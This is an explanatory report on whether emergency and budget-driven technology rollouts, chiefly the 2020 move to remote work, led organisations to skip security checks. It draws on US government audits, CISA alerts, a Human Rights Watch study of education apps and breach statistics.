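# Do crisis-driven technology rollouts skip security and oversight steps?

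## What is a crisis-driven rollout, and which checks can it skip?

On 17 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to let as many employees as possible work from home. Federal employees typically log in with a smart card, and someone whose card expired at home could not easily go to the office for a new one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned twelve agencies about the switch. According to its 2021 report, *Selected Agencies Overcame Technology Challenges to Support Telework*, eleven had trouble with expiring credentials. Five of them created temporary credentials, such as a username and password, for staff who could not collect a new card. Three temporarily let staff renew their cards online.

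The smart card is a form of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. When an employee logs in with only a username and password, anyone who steals the password may be able to log in as that employee. The agencies had a good reason to allow password-only logins, since employees would otherwise have been locked out during an emergency. But for anyone who moved from a card to a password, the check was weaker than before the pandemic.

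A crisis-driven rollout means putting a technology into use faster or more cheaply than usual because of an emergency or a budget shortfall. The telework case is mild, because all twelve agencies already had remote access and were extending it to many more people. Governments have also set up emergency benefit systems in a hurry, handed their IT to contractors to save money, and brought in software to do work that caseworkers used to do. More recently, organisations have begun to deploy AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools and accounts that people give them. The worry in each case is that the organisation skips checks it would normally make and that harm follows, but either assumption can be wrong.

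A crisis-driven rollout can result from time pressure, which leaves too little time for checks, or budget pressure, which leaves too little money or staff to do them. The two often occur together, but a city that hands its IT department to a contractor may negotiate for two years without any hurry and still lack the staff to tell whether the contractor is doing the job. People can go back and do postponed checks once an emergency ends, but a budget cut seldom has an end date, and the person who would have done the check may have left.

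Research on whether people cut corners under time pressure is mixed. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of studies of software work, includes a report that developers and testers communicated less under time pressure, which can let faults through. It also includes an experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news. In an interview study covered by *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), researchers found that the effect of time pressure on security behaviour depended on the workplace, the user and the task.

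### The checks in an ordinary rollout

To tell whether a rollout skipped a check, we need to know what an ordinary rollout includes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, describes one for organisations of any size or sector. *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) sets out seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select its controls (NIST's word for safeguards), implement them, assess them, authorise the system, and monitor it. These steps cover most of the checks that matter here.

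The council starts with vetting, which means examining a product, supplier or person before trusting them. It checks the supplier's finances and security record, and the background of the staff and contractors who will handle claimants' data. Vetting catches suppliers who cannot do the job and contractors with a history of fraud before the council depends on them. Supplier risk is now part of the standard paperwork. In June 2026, NIST finalised guidance on writing plans that cover supply-chain risk alongside security and privacy.

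The next step is risk assessment, in which the council works out what could go wrong with the system and how much harm it would do. NIST has organisations categorise a system by its impact before choosing its controls. The council would notice that this system holds bank details, and that a wrongly refused claim could lead to a family losing its home. If the council skips this step, the later checks may still happen, but the people doing them will not know what to look for.

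Staff then test the system on realistic claims, including unusual ones, and check the safeguards. In NIST's wording, assessors determine whether controls are "in place, operating as intended, and producing the desired results", so confirming that they were installed is not enough. Organisations may also hire specialists to try to break in, which is called penetration testing. Testing catches mistakes such as a rounding error in the payment formula or an administrator page open to the internet.

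Approval is the step where a senior official reviews the remaining risks and decides whether the system may go live. The official rarely finds a new fault, but approval catches known faults that nobody has taken responsibility for, because a named person who must accept the risk has a reason to ask how bad it is.

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may use a system and what they may do in it. Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task needs. For example, a council clerk can open the claims in her own district but cannot change the payment formula. Access control keeps outsiders out and limits the damage that a dishonest insider or a thief with a real account can do. These rules also apply in emergencies. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of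 safeguards, has an entry on managing temporary and emergency accounts automatically. Creating such an account in a crisis is therefore ordinary practice, but forgetting to close it afterwards is a failure of access control.

Logging means keeping a record of who did what and when. It prevents little by itself, but it lets staff notice an intrusion that got past the other defenses and work out what the intruder accessed or changed.

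Human review means that a person examines a system's decision before it takes effect and can change it. A clerk who sees each refusal but cannot reverse it is not reviewing it. Review catches cases where the software works as designed but is wrong about a person, for example because it has merged two claimants with the same name. None of NIST's seven steps covers human review, so a system can be secure, tested and approved and still wrongly refuse people.

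The last check is the later audit, in which someone independent compares the running system with what the organisation promised. Audits catch drift, such as a temporary account that is still open or a safeguard that somebody switched off for an afternoon and never switched back on. They can also reveal that earlier checks never happened. GAO's telework report is an audit of this kind.

Vetting, risk assessment, testing and approval all come before launch, so time pressure would probably affect them most. Access reviews, logging, human review and audits continue for as long as the system runs and cost money every month, so they seem more vulnerable to a tight budget. These are only expectations, and a real case may differ.

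### How a check goes missing

An organisation can openly drop or relax a required check by issuing a waiver, a formal decision that normally leaves a document with a name and a date. Waivers are the easiest kind of omission to study, and probably the easiest to reverse, because someone can look up which check the organisation waived and when.

A postponed check is one that staff put off until after the system is in use. They may sincerely intend to do it later, but once the system has launched, they no longer have the deadline that made them do the check. Organisations manage this with a written list of known weaknesses and dates for fixing them, which NIST calls a plan of action and milestones. The list only helps if staff keep it up to date, and GAO found that four of the twelve agencies it reviewed had not fully documented how they would fix weaknesses they had already identified.

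For other checks, someone fills in and signs the form without really looking. This is hard to spot from outside because the file seems complete. Some checks do happen but cover less than they should. Five of the agencies in GAO's audit, for example, relied on remote-access systems whose security assessments had left out some relevant controls.

Finally, people may leave out a check without deciding to or recording the omission. The gap then goes unnoticed until an auditor or an attacker finds it.

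The expired smart cards do not fit neatly into any of these, because the agencies replaced the card with something else. It makes sense to judge a substitute by what it catches. An online renewal that keeps the card working loses little, but a password catches less than a card does, so to that extent an agency that accepts one has dropped a check, regardless of its paperwork.

### Why pressure might remove checks, or protect them

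Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave the best-known reason to expect organisations to drop checks. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as bounded by three limits, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes more than staff will accept, or an accident happens. Managers' efforts to save money and staff's efforts to make the job easier both move work towards the accident limit. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thought they work only for as long as they continue.

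Rasmussen explained why skipped safety checks go unnoticed. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so that if one fails another will hold. Breaking one layer therefore has no immediate visible effect. A manager who skips a test sees the system run as well as before and concludes that the test was unnecessary. Meanwhile, someone in another department may be drawing the same conclusion about another layer. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrügge in 1987. People in ship design, cargo, passenger management and scheduling had each made locally reasonable decisions, but none of them could see the whole system.

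Rasmussen was writing about ferries and chemical plants, and about slow drift under commercial competition, so his model may not fully apply to a sudden shock like a pandemic. The cases he drew on are also accidents, so they don't show how many companies faced the same pressure without having one. His model plausibly explains how checks can disappear, but not how often they do.

Threat rigidity, an earlier theory that Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981, points at least partly in the opposite direction. They based it on existing studies and collected no new data, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They held that under threat, people take in less information, control moves up the hierarchy, and the organisation falls back on its best-learned response. On this theory, a council that has sent every new system through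 the same approval board for twenty years would probably do so in a crisis too, perhaps more stubbornly than usual.

Falling back on routine protects a check only if the check is part of the routine. If a council's well-learned routine is to get the service running, and it added the security test only last year, falling back on routine means dropping the test. Narrowed attention also weakens risk assessment, which depends on people thinking widely about what could go wrong. Staw and his co-authors expected control to loosen instead when a group blames the threat on its own failings or does not expect to win.

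Budget pressure makes the theory even harder to apply. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*, judged that most organisations cutting staff are under threat in the theory's sense, meaning they expect harm to their vital interests. But a blog post, *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), has notes on the 1981 paper that list both more formal procedures and more cost-cutting among the responses the theory predicts. If the notes are right, a threatened organisation keeps its rules while cutting the people who carry them out, so some of its checks may exist only on paper.

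It is unclear how well the theory holds up. *Shocking the Crowd* (2017), a study of how Chinese Wikipedia's editors responded to censorship, notes that the theory fits behaviour seen in organisations but that some experiments found no centralisation under threat. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of work and concluded that researchers have often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions, and still need to establish which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

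A crisis can also lead an organisation to add checks. *A Structuration Approach to Theorizing Cybersecurity Practice* (2026) describes an Indonesian bank that suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Over the following years, the bank set up a round-the-clock security centre, combined the logs from its two data centres, and added security gates to its software development. This crisis was itself a security failure, so it showed the need for better security more clearly than a pandemic would. The timing of a study also matters, because a researcher who looked at the bank during the attack and one who looked three years later could reach opposite conclusions.

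### Four questions to ask of each case

Neither theory settles what happened in any particular rollout. For that, four questions need answers, and they need them in order.

To tell whether a crisis caused a check to be skipped, we need to know whether the check was done before, because a gap found in 2021 may have nothing to do with the crisis in 2020. Officials at the telework agencies explained their shortcomings with reasons such as outdated documentation, which may well have been outdated before staff began working from home. Written rules are also an unreliable guide to past practice. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working to rule".

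If the check existed, a waiver is enough to show that it was dropped. For the other routes, an investigator has to look at what people actually did and whether any substitute caught the same things.

It also matters whether harm then rose more than in a comparison group, a set of similar cases without the rushed change, which shows what would probably have happened anyway. If burglaries go up all over town, a burglary at the house with the broken lock is weak evidence that the lock was to blame. The measure to compare is the incident rate, which is the number of security or operational failures in a period divided by the number of organisations or systems that could have had one. Dropped checks can distort this rate too, because an organisation that stops logging will tend to record fewer incidents even if the true number hasn't fallen.

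Whether the dropped check caused the rise is the hardest of the four questions, and the one where hindsight misleads most. Rasmussen warned that because people bend rules all the time, an investigator can easily find a broken rule behind any accident. He also thought that if one "root cause" had been absent, another would very likely have set off the same accident later. A skipped check and a later breach in the same organisation are therefore weak evidence that one caused the other. An incident that went through the exact gap the check used to cover is much better evidence, for instance an intruder using a stolen password to log in to an account that had lost its second proof of identity. A pattern across many organisations is better still, with the extra harm concentrated in those that dropped the check and smaller or absent in those that were just as rushed but kept it.

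## Which security steps were skipped when work and school moved home in 2020?

The federal telework audit is useful for these questions because GAO recorded what each agency had missed and often for how long. GAO started with 28 agencies that must keep running in a national emergency and looked up telework figures for 66 agencies and sub-agencies among them. It dropped any with fewer than 1,000 staff or with under 20% of staff eligible to telework, then sorted the rest into three groups by size. From each group it chose the two agencies with the smallest share of eligible staff teleworking in fiscal year 2018 and the two with the largest. The twelve included the FBI, the Social Security Administration and the National Park Service.

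Officials at each agency filled in a questionnaire and gave interviews. The auditors then checked the security paperwork for the systems staff used to log in from home against the NIST controls that matter most for remote access. There were 34 such controls for systems whose failure would do moderate harm and 46 for those whose failure would do severe harm. Eight of the twelve agencies had a gap of some kind.

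### Gaps that were older than the pandemic

Two agencies had not fully documented their security controls. The Social Security Administration's security plan, last updated in 2016, left out about half of the relevant controls, though officials said the controls themselves were in place. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had left out three controls and described a fourth incorrectly.

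Five agencies had incomplete assessments of their remote-access systems. Two of them, the National Park Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, use a system that the Department of the Interior runs. Interior had not finished assessing 18 of the controls. It had never scheduled eight of them for assessment, and the other ten assessments had been in progress since 2018, a delay that officials attributed to a shortage of staff and resources. Interior finished all 18 in May 2021, after the auditors pointed them out. At the Department of Transportation, which provides remote access for the Federal Highway Administration, the assessors had overlooked one item. The SEC and the Social Security Administration had carried out assessments, but their records were not detailed enough to show which controls they had assessed.

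Among the four agencies with incomplete repair plans, the Department of Homeland Security was just over two years late on repairs to nine controls in May 2021. It had therefore missed those deadlines well before its staff began working from home in 2020. It had issued waivers to give itself more time. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had listed 16 repairs in 2019 without setting a completion date for any of them, and its officials did not explain why. FBI officials blamed an administrative error for two repairs that were at least a year overdue.

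Only the Department of Transportation cited the pandemic as a reason for a gap. It had taken over repair lists from its component agencies and at first did not assess them, because of Covid-19 work, changing priorities and a lack of resources. Hurry in March 2020 can't be the original cause of most of the other gaps. Interior's seems to have come from budget pressure, and some of the rest from forgetfulness.

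The auditors reviewed documents and did no technical testing, so they may have missed documented controls that failed and undocumented controls that worked. They also chose the twelve agencies deliberately rather than at random, so the results can't be generalised to the whole government. GAO made nine recommendations to six agencies and now lists all nine as implemented, but doesn't say when it closed each one. The SEC told the auditors it expected to finish its two by December 2021 and early 2022.

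On 29 April 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published an alert titled *Microsoft Office 365 Security Recommendations*. Many organisations were adopting Office 365, Microsoft's online service for email, documents and chat, so that staff could work from home. CISA warned that "hasty deployment can lead to oversights in security configurations" and described the settings that organisations were getting wrong.

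The most serious omission concerned administrator accounts. The first accounts an organisation creates in Office 365 are Global Administrator accounts, which control everything in it. Anyone on the internet can try to log in to them, and Microsoft did not turn on multi-factor authentication for them by default. An attacker who gets a password at this stage can gain lasting access before the organisation has moved its staff across. Microsoft had introduced a feature that helps enforce multi-factor authentication, but customers still had to enable it. CISA also advised organisations to follow the principle of least privilege by using the Global Administrator account only when necessary and giving each administrator a narrower role.

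Ordinary accounts need the second proof too, because attackers use stolen mailboxes to send fraudulent emails to other organisations. Turning it on may not be enough, since some older email programs connect through protocols (POP3, IMAP and SMTP) that can't handle it. If an organisation leaves these protocols on, an attacker with a stolen password can use them to log in without the second proof.

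Office 365 can collect events from email, file storage and chat in a unified audit log, but an administrator had to enable the log before anyone could search it. CISA also recommended alerts for logins from suspicious locations and for accounts that send unusually many emails, and urged organisations to feed Office 365 logs into the system they already used to monitor the rest of their network.

CISA had reported much of this a year earlier. Since October 2018 it had been working with organisations that had hired outside firms to move their email to Office 365, and in May 2019 it published *Microsoft Office 365 Security Observations*. Three of the faults in that report reappear in the 2020 alert: administrators without multi-factor authentication, the unified audit log switched off, and the old email protocols. These organisations moved without the pressure of a pandemic, but most had no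 security team dedicated to the cloud. CISA reported that the oversights had led to compromised accounts.

The 2019 report also covered a password-copying feature that could let an intruder move from an organisation's own network into its cloud accounts, and the 2020 alert added the advice on roles and alerts. Another difference may help explain the cause. In 2019 CISA found organisations that were not recording what people did inside individual mailboxes. Microsoft had begun switching that recording on by default in January 2019, and the fault is missing from the 2020 list. For each of the three faults that persisted, the customer had to change a setting to be safe.

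That suggests hurry contributes to the problem but isn't its root cause. An administrator who is short of time, or who doesn't know the product, keeps the default settings. If those settings are weak, the organisation skips a check without anyone deciding to skip it. Hurry would make this more common, but CISA gave no counts in either document, so it is impossible to say by how much.

### Checks that staff relaxed or put off

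Other omissions do trace back to the pandemic. In the clearest case in GAO's audit, five agencies issued temporary credentials when smart cards expired. The auditors did not report how many employees used these credentials or how long they lasted.

Eight agencies also found it harder to install the updates that close known security holes in laptops. IT staff prefer to do this overnight, when nobody is using the machines, but people at home often disconnected at the end of the day. Four agencies told employees in advance to stay connected, and another prompted them to install updates at lunch or the end of the day. These substitutes seem reasonable, and officials at the eight agencies said they generally worked, but no auditor measured how late the updates were.

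For *Audit of Maintaining Cybersecurity in the Coronavirus Disease–2019 Telework Environment* (2021), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined units of the Army, Navy and Air Force, as well as the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies. One of its findings concerned unused accounts. An intruder who takes over an unused account may go unnoticed, because its owner isn't there to spot anything odd. Department rules therefore require administrators to disable accounts after 35 days without a login, and the Navy's own limit was 30 days.

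When the pandemic began, many people could not log in for weeks, and enforcing the rule would have locked them out. On 3 April 2020 a senior security official at the department let the officials who authorise systems extend the time limit. The Navy's cyber command extended it and documented the risk, so this was a proper waiver. The auditors found the decision understandable at first but doubted it was still appropriate once working conditions had settled. The command then told them it had gone back to the old rule.

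Elsewhere the temporary arrangement lasted longer. For *Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Implement Cybersecurity Protections* (2023), the Defense Department's inspector general checked six configuration settings on the remote-access software of ten parts of the department between December 2021 and September 2022. Six of the ten were still not disabling accounts that had been inactive for 35 days. Officials at three of the six attributed this to the pandemic. The other three gave unrelated reasons. The Marine Corps wanted to keep accounts open for deployed Marines, the Air Force for reservists, and the department's schools for teachers on summer holiday. An Air Force engineer said he hadn't known about the 35-day rule. Most of the six had no document in which an official formally accepted the risk.

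A seventh organisation, a task force under US Southern Command, had let people upload files from their own devices and was not scanning its main virtual desktop for malicious software. But the lapses were narrow. Together, the ten organisations had 53 of the 60 settings in place, and all ten enforced multi-factor authentication. On its own, the headline that seven of ten fell short gives a worse impression than the results support.

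Some teleworkers also missed required training in the rush. In the 2021 audit, DoD OIG sampled 153 of 27,791 teleworkers and found that 15 had not completed the required telework training, which includes information security. Nine had no approved telework agreement. Eleven of the 15 worked in one Army legal office, where the auditors sampled 30 people, and an administrator there said the office had been overwhelmed with more urgent duties. At the Defense Logistics Agency, all 45 people sampled had completed the training and had an approved agreement. The auditors took no earlier sample, so these figures don't show that training had got worse.

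The same auditors found that Army and Air Force administrators had not fixed known weaknesses in their virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links between a laptop and the office network, on time. VPNs had just become most staff's main way to connect to the office. The Army also had not written plans for the overdue repairs. The explanation was that administrators preferred fixing things to filling in paperwork. That was understandable in a crisis, but without a list it is hard to tell which repairs are still waiting.

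The department also relaxed security when it set up a temporary version of Microsoft Teams in spring 2020. Staff could use it from their own computers, and about a million people joined. Its rules banned several types of sensitive material, but no technical control stopped people from storing sensitive files on a home computer. The technical director of the responsible office said that such a block would also have stopped people on government machines. DoD OIG answered that those people had other approved tools for sensitive files. The office watched for transfers of more than 700 files at once, but a much smaller transfer could do a lot of damage. The department planned to close the environment in September 2020 but extended it twice, to June 2021.

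The most direct finding that organisations skipped steps concerns such tools in general. *DODIG-2023-079* (2023), an audit whose results DoD OIG announced in June 2023, examined the collaboration software that the department had used for pandemic telework. It found that components had not completed required cybersecurity steps before deploying the tools on their networks, and had not made sure that all the critical settings were in place. Unlike most of the gaps in GAO's audit, this finding answers the first of the four questions almost by itself, because a written rule required the steps before launch and the components launched without them. It does not show whether they had followed the rule more faithfully before 2020.

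### Tools that nobody had vetted

Schools were the least prepared. Many governments closed them within weeks and recommended apps and websites so that children could learn at home. *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (2022), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, is the largest study of these recommendations. It combined technical analysis of the products with a review of government policy in 49 of the world's most populous countries. Its methodology lists 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 products available as both, for a total of 163, one fewer than the 164 in the original announcement. Where a product came in both forms, researchers tested both if they could.

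Human Rights Watch reported that 146 of the products, about nine in ten, may have surveilled children and harvested their personal data. A school vetting a product would want to know what data it collects and who else receives them, and a technical test can answer much of that. Human Rights Watch said in a later release, reprinted by Counterview (2022), that few governments had checked whether the products they rapidly endorsed were safe for children.

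The study is good evidence that governments endorsed products without adequate vetting, but weaker evidence that the emergency caused this. It covered only endorsed products, with no comparison group of products that schools had chosen without time pressure, and many of those may have tracked children too. It's also unclear how many education ministries had a vetting procedure to skip. An endorsement can itself do harm, though, because parents may reasonably assume that somebody has checked a product their government recommends, and they may have no real way to refuse it during a school closure.

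Workers also chose unapproved tools. *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (2021) draws on a survey that the department's inspector general sent to 269,282 military and civilian staff in August 2020, of whom 56,057 answered. Thousands reported using video services, such as Zoom, that their part of the department had not provided. Another prohibited practice was using personal printers for official work, which 9,666 people said they had done. One respondent, whose job involved viewing outside companies' records, complained that the agency had barely told auditors which apps to avoid, so they were using many different ones.

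Missing equipment does not fully explain this, since 65% of those who used an outside video service said their component had given them every application they needed. The most common reasons for using outside services were that official computers or networks were too slow and that colleagues found it easier to work together on other products. Vetting a product protects an organisation only if people use that product. Only about a fifth of those invited responded, and some may not have wanted to admit breaking a rule, so the true extent is uncertain.

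### Did it help to have remote access already?

The twelve agencies that GAO reviewed had remote access before the pandemic, so telework mostly meant expanding it. Eight expanded their VPN service, seven added bandwidth and six needed more software licences. Assessors had already examined these systems, at least in part. The agencies did not have to choose, vet and approve an unfamiliar product in a fortnight, and the faults that CISA described arise when an organisation sets up something new. Officials at ten agencies also said the teams that watch for intrusions could do most of their job from home.

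The Defense Department comes closer to a comparison, because its components got the same order in the same month but were not equally prepared. The department's inspector general interviewed technology officials at ten of them. Four could switch to telework immediately: the Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency, the department's contract auditors and its information systems agency. The Marine Corps had been moving its staff to Office 365 since 2018, and most of the contract auditors already worked remotely. The other six struggled. At the Defense Contract Management Agency, only 4,000 of 9,200 teleworkers could connect at first.

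According to DoD OIG, this happened because the six had not fully tested their telework systems, although the department's pandemic plan and telework policy had required such tests. They had skipped this check years before the emergency. The Navy had learned of its network's limits in a bad-weather exercise but did not fix them because it lacked the money. That earlier budget pressure helped create the time pressure of March 2020.

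There is little evidence, though, that readiness to connect went with better security. DoD OIG said that some staff turned to unauthorised apps and personal equipment because their components were unprepared. That is plausible, but given the 65% figure, it can't explain every case. The Defense Intelligence Agency was the only organisation in these audits that clearly began with no agency-wide remote access. Its chief information officer kept dormant accounts open for longer as a result, and the agency did not finish rolling out a remote system until August 2022.

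The organisations that were ready for remote work did not consistently do better later. In the 2023 audit, the Defense Contract Management Agency, which had left more than half of its teleworkers unable to connect, was one of three organisations with all six settings in place. The Marine Corps, which had switched smoothly, lacked one, as did a branch of the information systems agency. Existing remote access probably spares an organisation the rushed choices of the first few weeks, but it doesn't ensure that someone later closes old accounts.

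## Did security incidents rise after the move to remote work?

Organisations did relax or postpone some checks in 2020, as GAO and CISA found. It is harder to tell whether harm followed, because nobody can count security incidents directly. Researchers count reports, and the number of reports depends on four things:

Reported incidents = organisations × attacks on each × share that succeed × share reported

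Suppose criminals attack each of 1,000 organisations ten times in a year. If 1% of those 10,000 attacks succeed, there are 100 incidents, and if organisations report half of them, the year's total is 50 reports. Here is what happens when one or two of the terms change:

| Case | Attacks on each | Share that succeed | Share reported | Actual incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
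| Attacks double | 20 | 1% | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Success rate doubles | 10 | 2% | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Organisations report everything | 10 | 1% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate doubles, reporting halves | 10 | 2% | 25% | 200 | 50 |

A doubled count therefore does not show that security controls got weaker, since more attacks or fuller reporting could also double it. The count can also stay flat when controls weaken, as in the last row, where attackers succeed twice as often but the total is unchanged.

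Sending staff home in a hurry could change several of these terms at once. Weaker logins raise the share of attacks that succeed, thousands of laptops on home networks may attract more attacks, and weaker monitoring lowers the share reported. Calculating incidents per organisation adjusts for only one of the four terms, the number of organisations.

### Two studies that point to a rise

Montana's Department of Justice keeps a database of breaches that affected state residents. Ozer, Bastug and colleagues (2024), in *The Shifting Landscape of Cybersecurity*, used it to compare the two years before 1 April 2020 with the two years after. Incidents slightly more than doubled, from 686 to 1,441, and the number of people affected rose from 242,973 to 403,302. Two-thirds of the breaches affected fewer than ten Montana residents.

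Ozer and colleagues could not calculate a breach rate, because nobody knows how many organisations hold data on Montanans. They also had no comparison group. They dropped every record with missing information, so if companies filled in their forms more completely after 2020, the count would have risen even without more breaches. Most importantly, they could not tell which breaches were related to remote work. The database doesn't record causes, and most of the 100 randomly chosen notification letters they read from each year were vague. One company told its customers only that a "security incident took place".

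The median incident lasted nine days in the first period and four in the second. If monitoring had got worse, breaches should have lasted longer, unless the longest ones went unnoticed and never reached the database. Ozer and colleagues suggested that security staff had become more vigilant, or that attackers were getting what they wanted faster. The second explanation fits ransomware well, because attackers who lock an organisation's files soon reveal themselves. But the median time to report a breach rose from 106 days to 131, which Ozer and colleagues thought might be due to disrupted working arrangements.

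*Covid-19 and cyber risk in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2021), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, compared industries using security events that Advisen, a data company, had collected from public sources, mostly in the United States. For each industry outside health care, it plotted the frequency of events between the end of February and June 2020 against an estimate of how many of its jobs people could do from home. Industries with more such jobs had more events, and finance ranked high on both.

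The data cover only four months of publicly known events, with no earlier period for comparison. Finance would probably have ranked high in 2019 too, because banks hold money that criminals want. Aldasoro and colleagues described its exposure as already large. The estimate also measures how many people could work from home, not how many did or how hastily their employers arranged it.

The bulletin includes better evidence that attacks increased. It cites the security company Check Point, which saw Covid-related attacks grow from fewer than 5,000 a week in February to more than 200,000 a week in late April. Some of these attacks would probably have happened anyway under another pretext. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that the same attackers were pursuing the same aims with the same methods, but had new opportunities.

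The bulletin also reports an April 2020 survey of financial firms. At 45% of them, staff working from home had overwhelmed the remote-access systems. A third had continuity plans that did not cover prolonged home working, and a fifth said the pandemic had interrupted their network operations. These answers show that many firms were unprepared, but they are about capacity. A remote-access system can be overloaded and still be secure, and the bulletin does not compare incidents at overloaded firms with those at the others.

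An incident's date can also give the wrong idea of its cause. The hackers who hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, a supplier to thousands of companies and government agencies, gained access in March 2020. Any before-and-after count would include that breach in the pandemic total, but the hackers got in through a trusted supplier's product rather than someone's home laptop.

### A count that fell

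Publicly reported data breaches in the US fell in 2020, the year when offices closed. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that helps victims of identity crime, counted 1,108 that year, down from 1,473 in 2019, according to its *2020 Annual Data Breach Report Reveals 19 Percent Decrease in Breaches* (2021). Those totals give a fall of 25%, not 19%. A 19% fall would imply a 2019 total of about 1,370, so the Center may have been using a revised figure.

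The Identity Theft Resource Center reported in *Reports 30 Percent Decrease in Data Breaches so Far in 2020* (2020) that breaches were down 30% on the year before by the end of September 2020, but this result depends heavily on how it counted one incident. Criminals broke into Blackbaud, which provides technology to charities, schools and health organisations, and stole information belonging to more than 475 of its customers. The Center treated this as a single breach. By the end of September, 247 of those customers had sent out their own notices, and if each notice counts separately, the fall is 10%.

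Counting one breach for each of the 475 customers would bring the full-year total for 2020 to about 1,580, more than in 2019. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Center would have to recount the 2019 supplier breaches in the same way, but it shows that a counting rule can turn a rise into a fall. The counting rule may also affect the Montana figures, since the database is organised by business and might include many Blackbaud customers.

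Blackbaud's breach is also poor evidence about remote work. The company told its customers about the breach on 16 July 2020, but it may have started months earlier. According to Alberta OIPC's *P2020-ND-195* (2020), a notice from the Canadian province's privacy regulator, the stolen data came from backups covering 7 February to 20 May 2020, which suggests the breach began before most offices closed.

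Experts disagreed about why these figures fell. The Center said criminals had lost interest in stealing consumers' data in bulk and were using stolen passwords and ransomware against businesses, which pays better. Its chief executive, Eva Velasquez, also told CNBC that organisations were on high alert, a remark that Poremba (2021) repeated on an IBM blog as a sign that security teams were coping well. Risk Based Security, a firm that tracks breaches, didn't think the number of breaches had fallen. In a statement reproduced in BreachExchange's *2020 sees huge increase in records exposed in data breaches*, one of its executives attributed the lower count to delayed reporting, disruption at government sources and less news coverage. The total of 1,108 is consistent with all of these explanations.

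If companies across the country took 25 days longer to report, as those in the Montana study did, and breaches happened at a steady pace, the delay would have moved about 25 days' worth of reports from 2020 into 2021. That is roughly 7% of a year's reports, enough to explain some of the fall but not most of it.

Reported incidents rose sharply in 2021. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2021 Annual Data Breach Report Sets New Record for Number of Compromises* lists 1,603 incidents from cyberattacks alone, compared with 1,108 incidents of every kind in 2020. This rise may reconcile the national figures with Montana's, because Ozer and colleagues' second period runs to April 2022. If Montana followed the national pattern, much of its doubling came a year or more after the rush to remote work.

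That timing doesn't rule out an effect of hurry. Some temporary arrangements stayed in place long after the emergency, and an intruder can use an old gap as easily as a new one. But ransom payments were also growing, which gave criminals a much stronger reason to attack everyone, whether or not they had moved in a hurry. Coveware, a company whose figures the Center cites, put the average payment at under $10,000 in late 2018 and over $233,000 by the end of 2020. The causes also became harder to separate, because the number of notices with no stated root cause grew by more than 190% in 2021, to 607.

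### Fewer incidents, or less monitoring?

A random survey avoids some of these problems, because interviewers ask organisations whether they had an incident instead of waiting for a notice. The UK government runs one every year. Its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2020* (2020) covered 1,348 businesses and 337 charities, interviewed between October and December 2019, just before the pandemic. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2021* (2021) covered 1,419 businesses and 487 charities, interviewed between October 2020 and January 2021.

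The share of businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months fell from 46% to 39%. Small businesses had the largest fall, from 62% to 39%, while the share of charities stayed at 26%. Because the question covers twelve months, the later answers include two to five months before the first UK lockdown, which would make any change look smaller.

The same survey shows that some safeguards became less common, which the American audits could not measure because they had no earlier figures:

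| Safeguard | Businesses, 2020 survey | Businesses, 2021 survey | Charities, 2020 survey | Charities, 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of users | 38% | 32% | 38% | 29% |
| Up-to-date malware protection | 88% | 83% | 78% | 69% |
| Network firewalls | 83% | 78% | 72% | 57% |

The share of businesses using security monitoring tools also fell, from 40% to 35%. In interviews, organisations said it was harder to monitor staff remotely. One small business admitted, "We've let it slip." Other organisations had strengthened their defences by adopting multi-factor authentication sooner than planned.

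The UK government thought reported breaches had possibly fallen because businesses were less aware of them. It also considered that many firms were trading less and may have been less visible to attackers. Another possibility was that criminals had shifted their attention to medium-sized firms, though the survey could not confirm this. The interviewers had also changed the wording of some answers, but the answers they left unchanged became less common as well.

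Reduced monitoring may explain part of the fall in reported breaches, but probably not all of it. The share of businesses using each kind of monitoring fell by five or six percentage points, while the share reporting a breach fell by seven. If only the firms that gave up monitoring stopped noticing breaches, nearly all of them must have been finding breaches before, and only through monitoring. It is more likely that firms that kept their tools also noticed less. Most reported attacks are phishing emails, which firms rely on employees to spot and report.

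This explanation doesn't fit charities well, because they lost more monitoring than businesses did but reported just as many breaches as before. Actual breaches at charities may have risen, with weaker monitoring hiding the increase. The UK government suggested instead that charities had a less disruptive year because they had a longer history of home working and of staff using their own devices.

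An employee can overlook a fraudulent email, but a firm usually notices when its money has gone or its files won't open, so one way to compare the surveys is to look at losses like these. In the 2020 survey, 19% of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack lost money or data, compared with 21% in the 2021 survey. Multiplying by the share that had identified any breach gives about 9% of all businesses in the first survey and 8% in the second.

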